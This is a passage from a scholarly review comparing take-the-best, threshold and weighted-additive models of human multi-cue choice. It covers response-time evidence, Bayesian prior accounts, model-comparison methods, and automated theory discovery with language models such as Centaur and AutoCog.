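F. Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky found different results with displayed information in 2007. They made take-the-best and the rational model more realistic by letting people weight the cues differently and make errors. In their generalised take-the-best, a person's search order can vary, but they are more likely to check heavily weighted cues early. They still stop at the first cue that differs between the options.

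This change makes it almost impossible to tell the two strategies apart by people's choices. Suppose the weights are .4, .3, .2 and .1, and the pair is 1000 against 0110. The first three cues distinguish these objects. The person comes to the first cue before the other two with probability .4 / (.4 + .3 + .2), or 44%, and so chooses the first object 44% of the time. A generalised rational model in which people choose each object in proportion to the evidence for it also gives .4 / .9. The two models agree on every other pair too, and adding a parameter to the rational model for how decisively people favour the object with more evidence only makes that model more flexible.

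Bergert and Nosofsky therefore turned to response times. Someone using generalised take-the-best is quick if they soon find a difference. Someone who adds up the evidence is quick if one object has much more of it. Two pairs show how these can conflict:

| Pair | Cues take-the-best needs, on average | Evidence for each object |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 against 0111 | 1 | .4 against .6 |
| 1000 against 0000 | about 2 | .4 against 0 |

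In the first pair, every cue distinguishes the objects, so a person using take-the-best can decide on the first cue they check. But the evidence is nearly balanced, which should slow down a person who adds it up. In the second pair, all the evidence favors one object, but only one cue differs, and a person using take-the-best may take a while to find it.

As Pachur describes the task, participants saw pictures of two insects that differed in features such as the body, eyes, legs and antennae, and judged which was more poisonous. They first learned from feedback, then judged pairs that included new insects. Response times and estimated weights both indicated that the vast majority of participants used generalised take-the-best. In another experiment, Bergert and Nosofsky designed the task so that participants more or less had to add up the cues. Response times then changed to the pattern expected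 from adding, which shows that the method can detect both kinds of process.

The insect result is some of the best evidence for take-the-best when the information is visible, and it is hard to reconcile with a network in which conflicting cues slow people down. It applies to people whose training gave them no reason to combine cues, since doing so led to the same answers as take-the-best.

However, the experiment doesn't favour a toolbox of separate strategies over a single adjustable spanner. A person with a very low threshold also stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options, so they would have the same response times as someone using take-the-best. For most of its participants, the experiment does rule out weighing all the cues.

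Not all studies of people who seem to use take-the-best agree with this. Anita Söllner and Arndt Bröder compared the toolbox and the spanner directly in 2016, and Pachur cites their study, among others, as evidence that later cues still affect response times or confidence.

A defender of the toolbox can explain an effect on confidence by saying that people might choose by the best cue and then look at the others when the experimenter asks how sure they are. An effect on the time before the choice is harder to explain this way. It suggests that some people classified as users of take-the-best had a higher threshold than the rule allows, or were weighing all the cues, with weights that fell steeply from the best cue to the worst. But a threshold model in which people stop at the first cue has the same difficulty, so these results count against early stopping in general rather than the toolbox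 in particular.

*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* uses response times in a similar way to study preferences in political science experiments. The researchers grouped people by the strategy that best described their choices, then checked whether each group was slower when the options tied on some attributes. Ties should slow only users of take-the-best, who have to move on to another attribute. The response times strongly supported the classification. This makes it less likely that the labels are just a summary of people's choices, but people with a low threshold would also be slower after a tie.

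### Heuristics as very strong expectations

The third account is about how people learn cue weights. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, by Parpart, Jones and Love, starts from Bayesian inference, in which a person combines a prior (what they expected before seeing any data) with what they observe. The data almost entirely determine the conclusion when the prior is weak and have little influence when it is strong.

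For tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that a person knows which direction each cue points in but not how much it matters. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a width of η. When η is very large, the weights come almost entirely from the data, as in ordinary regression. As η shrinks, the data matter less and less, and the expected value of every weight approaches the same small number:

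η × √(2/π), or about .8η

Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which object a person chooses. If all the weights are equal, the person is counting cues, which is tallying.

Take-the-best needs a different prior. In ordinary regression, the weight of one cue depends on how it overlaps with the others. A prior that suppresses these overlaps makes the person treat each cue as if it were the only one. When the suppression is complete, a cue with validity v gets a weight of 2v − 1, so validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6 give weights of .8, .6, .4 and .2.

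The person then follows the single cue with the strongest output. When an object with cue values 1000 is compared with one with 0110, the outputs are .8 for the first object and .6 and .4 for the second, so the person chooses the first, as take-the-best predicts. If they instead counted the outputs on each side, as in tallying, they would choose the second. With a weak prior, both decision rules give the same answer as regression.

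This mathematical connection is real, but a strong prior alone doesn't make take-the-best an extreme case. The prior explains why a person would ignore the overlaps between cues, but not why they would decide by the strongest cue instead of counting or adding. Parpart and colleagues build that step into the model separately. The model also uses every cue before finding the strongest output, so it doesn't explain when people stop searching.

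Parpart and colleagues ran their models on 20 data sets that researchers had used to show how well heuristics perform. In all 20, the most accurate version had a prior of intermediate strength, between regression and the heuristic. These simulations had no human participants. They show that someone who could use the intermediate prior would be more accurate than someone using take-the-best, but Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people can use it. The calculations may be too hard, in which case the heuristics would be useful approximations. Or people may perform them, and the heuristics may fit people's choices only because a more sophisticated process would produce similar ones.

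Practice could help distinguish these possibilities. With any prior short of the extreme, a person will learn from enough experience that two cues overlap and that agreement between them means little. A person who uses take-the-best will not learn this, however many pairs they judge.

### Can each side explain anything?

Critics complain that a toolbox is too easy to defend, because a proponent can always add another strategy when none of the existing ones fits a person. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this "strategy sprawl". Each strategy may be simple, but a toolbox with enough of them can describe anybody, including people who are guessing. Allowing only one or two strategies would avoid the problem but defeat the purpose of the toolbox, which was to explain why people differ.

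A single mechanism can be just as flexible. If a researcher can choose a threshold for each person and task, then someone who stops early has a low threshold, someone who reads everything has a high one, and someone who changes how much they read has changed their threshold. Sensitivity in the network can be adjusted in the same way. A threshold or sensitivity inferred from someone's behaviour doesn't explain that behaviour, and neither does the name of a strategy.

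Scheibehenne and colleagues propose to settle such disputes with Bayes factors. The researcher calculates how probable the observed choices are under each model, averaged over all the settings the model allows, and divides one model's average by the other's. A flexible model usually has some setting that fits well, but it also has many that fit badly, and these lower its average. Their toolbox model has a setting, β, for the probability of using each strategy, and it weights the strategies' predictions by these probabilities in the average.

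To see how much this matters, suppose two people each judge 20 pairs like the one with six cues, and slip on 10% of their choices whatever strategy they use. One person's choices match take-the-best's predictions 18 times out of 20, and the other's match 14 times. The table compares the probability of each person's choices under four models, with the probability under take-the-best alone set to 1. The threshold can lie anywhere from 0 to 5.

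| Model | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best alone | 1 | 1 |
| One threshold for all 20 choices | .70 | .70 |
| Toolbox, one strategy for all 20 choices | .50 | .50 |
| Toolbox, a new selection for every choice | .14 | 6.7 |

For the first person, the toolbox with a new selection for every choice can match take-the-best perfectly if the probability of using take-the-best is set to 1. The evidence still favors take-the-best by about 7 to 1, because most of the toolbox's other settings predict a mixture of answers that didn't occur. For the second person, the evidence favors the toolbox by nearly the same margin. Adding strategies therefore carries a penalty, but it is worthwhile when people really do vary their strategy.

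The threshold model and the toolbox model in which each person keeps one strategy are almost equally well supported for both people. The small difference comes entirely from assuming that thresholds run up to 5 and that the two strategies are equally likely beforehand, so more choices of this kind wouldn't distinguish the models.

*The right tool for the job* (Newell and Lee, 2011) tested this directly in two experiments. People differed in how much evidence they considered, but each person was consistent. By minimum description length, a threshold model described this better than a toolbox model in which people select take-the-best or the rational model with some probability for every decision. Consistent people are like the first person in the example, so a model that selects a new strategy each time was bound to describe them poorly. Newell and Lee call this version of the toolbox "naive",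 and few proponents of the toolbox would defend it. Their result is good evidence against random switching, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people settle on one strategy and keep it.

Counting a model's adjustable quantities doesn't show how flexible it is, either. Scheibehenne and colleagues illustrate this with two laws about how strong a light or sound seems. Each has two adjustable numbers, but under Fechner's law the sensation always grows more slowly as the stimulus gets stronger, while under Stevens's law it can grow more slowly or faster, so Stevens's law can fit more results. Similarly, the threshold and the probability of selecting a strategy are each a single number, but in the example above, varying the probability can produce many more patterns of choices.

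Proponents can also make the toolbox less flexible by specifying how people select from it, as Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto do in their theory of strategy selection learning. In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) explains that people have an expectation of how well each strategy will do, select strategies in proportion to these expectations, and update the expectations with experience. If someone's expectation is 100 for adding up cues and 20 for take-the-best, they will use take-the-best on about 17% of trials. If the payoffs then change and take-the-best earns another 20 points, they will use it on about 29%.

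People should therefore be slow to abandon a strategy that has served them well, as Bröder and Schiffer found when they changed the payoffs after 80 trials. Rieskamp also reanalysed the experiments by Newell, Weston and Shanks and found that people didn't anticipate from the start which strategy would succeed. A theory of this kind can be tested in ways that a bare list of strategies can't. But an equally specific rule for how people raise and lower a threshold might produce the same gradual change.

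### Observations that would separate the views

Bröder and Newell, who had worked with the toolbox and spanner accounts respectively, concluded in 2008 that the data didn't allow a clear decision between them. A researcher can describe any apparent change of strategy as a shift in the threshold, and vice versa. Either description fits the strong link between payoffs and the use of take-the-best in the share-market experiments.

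Better data could separate them, because the accounts disagree about more than choices.

| What happens | Take-the-best | Middling threshold | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first difference is on a weak cue | The person stops | The person looks further | All visible cues count |
| Lower cues contradict a strong first cue | No effect | No effect once the person has stopped | Slower and less confident |
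| It starts to pay to use more cues | A jump to another strategy | Search lengthens by degrees | Weights even out by degrees |

The first row is the most direct test of the spanner account. An experimenter could let people buy cues and check whether the same person stops buying after a cue with a validity of .95 distinguishes the options, and after a cue with a validity of .60 does. Someone using take-the-best would stop in both cases, while someone with a threshold between the two would stop only after the better cue. The critical pairs in the secret-society experiment couldn't show this difference because the best cue always came first and always distinguished the women.

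The two accounts also predict different distributions of how much evidence people want. If everyone has a threshold, the amounts should vary fairly smoothly, with many people in the middle, whereas people who select from a few strategies should fall into clusters, with few in between. Researchers would need many trials per person to see the difference, because errors make clusters look like a smooth range.

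Proponents of the toolbox could respond to people in the middle by adding a strategy of stopping once two cues agree. The simulated people in Moshagen and Hilbig's study already used something similar, choosing the first object to collect three favourable cues. That rule could be described as a new strategy in the toolbox or as an accumulation model with a threshold of three and equal cue weights. The simulated people's behaviour would fit both descriptions equally well.

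The best protection against this kind of relabelling is to predict behaviour in new situations. Researchers could estimate a person's threshold, sensitivity or strategy from one set of pairs, keep it fixed, and predict what the same person looks up, how long they take and what they choose in another set with different cue validities. A threshold of 2 and take-the-best each imply a definite point at which the person will stop looking up the new cues. Glöckner, Hilbig and Jekel took a step in this direction by predicting from one environment to another, and their results favoured a single mechanism. This kind of test has not yet shown whether that mechanism also describes people who have to recall the cues.

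## How well does take-the-best predict choices compared with other models?

Brighton and Gigerenzer argued that researchers should judge a heuristic by whether another model predicts better. Several teams have since looked for models that predict better than take-the-best, and in the latest work, AI systems propose the theories and run the experiments. Much of this research goes back to a small experiment that Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen published in 2014.

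### Seventy-nine people and four experts

Hilbig and Moshagen asked 79 people which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts had rated each product plus or minus, and participants knew how reliable each expert was (validities of .90, .80, .70 and .60). All the ratings stayed on the screen, with the most reliable expert at the top. Each person made 96 choices, 32 for each of three types of pair, without feedback during the task.

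Take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy disagree on only one of the three types of pair, such as 1000 against 0110. The weighted sums for this type are close (.4 against .5), so someone who adds up the ratings may often make mistakes. Bröder and Schiffer's method assumes that people make mistakes equally often on every type, so it can leave such a person unclassified. Hilbig and Moshagen therefore added a version of the weighted-additive strategy that allows more errors when the sums are closer. They also added a catch-all model that can fit any pattern, to identify people who used a strategy not on the list.

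| Best description of the person | Original method | Extended method |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive, constant errors | 44 | 23 |
| Weighted-additive, more errors when sums are close | not included | 46 |
| Take-the-best | 3 | 3 |
| Tallying | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing | 3 | 4 |
| Unclassified | 29 | 3 |

With the extended method, some version of the weighted-additive strategy described 69 of the 79 people best, and take-the-best described three (4%). In Bröder's experiment with displayed cues, take-the-best described 28% of people best.

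Accuracy doesn't explain why so few people used take-the-best. Suppose the best expert favours the first product and the next two experts favour the second (1000 against 0110). If the experts err independently, the best expert's rating gives odds of .9/.1, or 9, in favour of the first product, and the other two ratings give odds of (.8/.2) × (.7/.3), or 9.3, in favour of the second. People could therefore have followed the best expert alone on such pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. Most apparently preferred to use all the ratings, which they could see for free.

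### Does it depend on what people know about the cues?

In Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, the explanation for such differences is what people know about the cues. Their model is a simulated learner that practises on many decision problems from one environment while economising on computation. The strategy it arrives at depends on what it knows beforehand:

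- If it knows how the cues rank, it relies on one cue.
- If it knows only which direction each cue points in, it weights the cues equally.
- If it knows neither, it learns to combine the cues with different weights.

Binz and his colleagues confirmed predictions of the model in three experiments in which people compared objects described by continuous features. These results may help explain why the evidence on take-the-best is so mixed. They fit the share-market experiments, for instance, where people followed take-the-best more often after a hint about the order of the cues.

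Hilbig and Moshagen's participants also knew how the experts ranked, yet most of them combined the ratings. But they knew each expert's exact reliability too, so they had all they needed to calculate a weighted sum. The prediction for people who know only a ranking doesn't clearly apply to them.

In a follow-up, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to generate thousands of realistic problems. They trained a neural network to solve these problems and compared it with people in 15 experiments on learning and decision making. The network predicted people's choices better than several established models, although it had no built-in heuristics. One learning process might therefore produce both one-cue judgements and equal weighting. But the network's accuracy doesn't show whether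 people look through cues one at a time.

### Counting first, then asking the best expert

Another approach is to use AI to look for a better explanation of existing data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments, using more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments, including Hilbig and Moshagen's. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training, about eight people in Hilbig and Moshagen's experiment, and compared how well models predicted those participants' choices.

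They asked a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain how participants had chosen. One explanation it generated was that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than take-the-best, tallying or the weighted-additive strategy.

It was still far from the best possible prediction. On the Akaike information criterion, a score on which lower is better, the counting rule had 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. Binz and colleagues therefore inspected the ten choices on which Centaur had the largest advantage. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings but with the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the tie-break with an average of the two heuristics, in which each expert's weight is:

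σ × (take-the-best weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

The take-the-best weights are 1, .5, .25 and .125, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. This model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

An average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so Binz and colleagues aren't justified in concluding that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. When σ is .75, the combined model gives the experts weights of 1, .63, .44 and .34. Subtracting .5 from each validity and scaling the top weight to 1 gives 1, .75, .5 and .25. The weighted-additive strategy that lost the comparison used raw validities, which give much flatter weights of 1, .89, .78 and .67. The result may therefore show only that people trust the best expert more than raw validities imply.

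The comparison was also unfair to take-the-best. Binz and colleagues represented it as a weighted sum and assumed that people are less consistent when the sums are close. Under this assumption, someone who chooses 1000 over 0000 in 98% of trials would choose 1000 over 0111 in only 62%. Someone who stops at the first expert would be equally consistent on both pairs. But Hilbig and Moshagen had assumed a constant error rate for take-the-best and still found only three people who used it.

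Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, then automated the search on the same data. They started from take-the-best, tallying or the weighted-additive strategy, and a language model revised the starting model five times. Each time, it received the choices that Centaur had predicted better. The final models scored 80.7 on average and 71.7 at best. Several gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which puts them between take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy. However, the language model had seen many of the choices later used to score its models, so the researchers needed new participants to find out whether the improvement was real.

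### An automated search with new participants

In Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, an AI system called AutoCog collected new data as it went along. It works in cycles:

1. The system holds two rival theories, each written as a program that predicts choices. For each theory, a language model designs an experiment in which that theory should do better than its rival.
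2. Twenty-five people recruited online take part in each experiment.
3. A language model compares both theories with all the results so far, and the system revises or replaces the weaker one.

The researchers first tested the system on simulated people. When the simulated people used take-the-best, the system found the rule, even though it had started from other strategies. It needed many more cycles to approximate an odd strategy, such as always following the least reliable expert, so it may overlook unusual strategies.

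For the first search with real people, the researchers again used favourable and unfavourable ratings, and started the system with take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy. After five cycles, with ten experiments and 250 participants, the system had two new theories. In the first, a person adds up the experts' ratings, weighting each by vᵞ, where v is the expert's validity and the exponent γ varies from person to person. The table shows the effect of the exponent with Hilbig and Moshagen's four experts.

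| Exponent (γ) | Weights of the four experts | 1000 against 0110 | 1000 against 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0110 | 0111 |
| 1 | .90, .80, .70, .60 | 0110 | 0111 |
| 3 | .73, .51, .34, .22 | 0110 | 0111 |
| 6 | .53, .26, .12, .05 | 1000 | 1000 |

An exponent of 0 amounts to tallying, and a high exponent produces the same choices as take-the-best. An exponent of 3 gives nearly the same relative weights as validity minus .5, so someone whose exponent is above 1 isn't necessarily distorting the experts' reliability.

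The second theory is a mixture in which a person uses take-the-best with some probability on each choice and otherwise adds up the ratings, again with a flexible exponent.

Jagadish and colleagues compared each theory's predictions with the share of people who chose each product, squaring the difference for every pair and averaging the results. The weighting rule had a mean squared error of .010 and the mixture .048, which correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 22 percentage points.

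The weighting rule had an error of .038 on Hilbig and Moshagen's data, which the system had not used in its search, compared with .054 for the weighted-additive strategy, .076 for take-the-best and .078 for tallying. This is better evidence for the rule than a good fit to the original data. Earlier automated searches had found similar weighting rules, but those searches used Hilbig and Moshagen's data and involved some of the same researchers.

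### Why does it matter that both theories survived?

The system could have dropped take-the-best, but both of its final theories include it, one as an extreme setting of a single rule and the other as a separate strategy. Psychologists had already been debating these two positions for years.

The two theories had not been tested equally, though. AutoCog always ends with two theories, whatever their quality. The weighting rule had been kept since the second cycle, but the mixture was the latest replacement for the other theory, and no experiment had yet been designed to challenge it.

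The large difference in error doesn't settle the debate either, because of how Jagadish and colleagues scored the theories. They simulated people with settings drawn at random from ranges fixed in advance, rather than fitting each theory to the participants. In the mixture, the probability of using take-the-best ranged from 0 to 1, so on average the simulated people used it for about half of their choices. If real people mix the strategies but use take-the-best for only a tenth of their choices, this version of the mixture will predict badly. It also assumes that people select a strategy anew for every choice, as does the "naive" toolbox that Newell and Lee tested.

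The weighting rule could succeed even if people often chose as take-the-best predicts. The rule's exponent ranged from 0 to 10. With Hilbig and Moshagen's four experts, any exponent above about 5 gives the higher total to the product that take-the-best predicts, in every pair. About half of the simulated people would therefore tend to choose as take-the-best predicts, though less consistently when the two products' totals were close.

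### When experts give graded ratings

In a second search, experts could give ratings from 0 to a maximum such as 5. Take-the-best ignores the size of a difference, so a person using it would follow the best expert whether that expert rated the products 5 and 4 or 5 and 0. The system started with take-the-best and tallying and discarded both within two cycles.

It again ended with two theories, both of which use weighted sums. In the first, called Diminishing Returns, an extra point matters less when the rating is already high. The value of a rating x is:

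(x + s)ᵅ − sᵅ

where α is at most 1 and s is a positive number. If α is .5 and s is 1, going from 0 to 1 adds .41, but going from 4 to 5 adds only .21. In the second theory, a person treats every rating above some threshold as satisfactory and ignores further differences. Both had an error of .018 over the ten experiments. The researchers preferred Diminishing Returns because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split on 54% of the pairs, compared with 20% for its rival.

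They then tested Diminishing Returns on new participants, after publicly registering their predictions. In the first experiment, 50 people judged pairs for which Diminishing Returns and one of the older strategies predicted different choices. Where the other strategy was take-the-best, 63% of choices matched Diminishing Returns and 37% matched take-the-best. Diminishing Returns also matched 63% of choices when compared with the weighted-additive strategy and 68% when compared with tallying.

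Another 100 people took part in a second experiment on diminishing sensitivity itself. One kind of question set a one-point advantage among low ratings against an equal advantage among high ratings, as in 1, 4, 2, 2 against 0, 5, 2, 2. People chose the product with the low-range advantage 58% of the time. (Someone who simply trusts the first expert more than the second would also choose the first product here, so the test is only clean if the experts' reliability is balanced across questions.)

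The other kind of question raised all the ratings by the same amount, which should weaken people's preferences. The share choosing the predicted product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. This drop was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = .036), but the usual 95% interval includes zero (−0.3 to 6.1 percentage points). The evidence for diminishing sensitivity therefore comes mainly from the first kind of question.

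In September 2026, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues reported a search in which Centaur replaced the participants for 25 cycles (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*). They compared the resulting theories with people's choices in the ten earlier experiments with graded ratings.

| Theory | Source of the theory | Error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing Returns | These ten experiments | .018 | 13 |
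| Threshold | These ten experiments | .018 | 13 |
| Ordered search with a weighted sum in reserve | Simulated choices | .021 | 14 |
| Advantages relative to the largest difference | Simulated choices | .034 | 18 |
| Take-the-best | Existing heuristic | .110 | 33 |
| Tallying | Existing heuristic | .161 | 40 |

The first two theories had an advantage because the system developed them on the same experiments used to test them. The .021 result is more impressive because that theory was developed from simulated choices alone. The theory also keeps part of take-the-best: a person goes through the experts from most to least reliable and may stop at one whose ratings differ enough, but adds up the weighted ratings if no expert's ratings do. It could do well because people search this way, or because its several adjustable settings let it imitate a weighted sum. The experiments recorded no search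 data that could distinguish these explanations.

The preset ranges add to the error of take-the-best. Averaged over its ranges, the simulated users follow the rule on about 85% of choices. If every real participant always followed take-the-best, its predictions would still be off by 15 percentage points on every pair, an error of about .022. That is more than the error of the best theories in the table, but only a fifth of take-the-best's actual error of .110, so most of its error must come from people choosing differently from the rule. Some of it may be due to the graded ratings, since Gigerenzer and Goldstein devised take-the-best for yes-or-no cues.

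### What about individuals, and people working from memory?

AutoCog's measure of error is a group average, so it can't show whether a few people always use take-the-best or many people occasionally choose as the heuristic predicts.

In the registered experiment, participants varied widely in how often they agreed with each model on the pairs where take-the-best and Diminishing Returns disagreed. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 14 of the 50 agreed with take-the-best more often than with Diminishing Returns. Some of those 14 may have been guessing or weighting the best expert very heavily, rather than using take-the-best.

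Jagadish and colleagues' experiments also gave people little reason to stop early. The ratings and the experts' reliability were on the screen and free to view. The researchers blocked answers for the first second and a half to make sure participants looked at everything. Participants received no feedback after their choices, so unlike those in some earlier studies, they couldn't learn whether ignoring some of the ratings was worthwhile.

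None of the automated searches has covered inference from memory, where take-the-best described about half of the people in the murder experiments. The weighting rule could account for that higher share with larger exponents, but it doesn't predict that exponents rise when people have to recall the facts. It also doesn't predict how long they take to choose. To compare the theories fairly, researchers would need to repeat the search with memorised ratings and record response times as well as choices.
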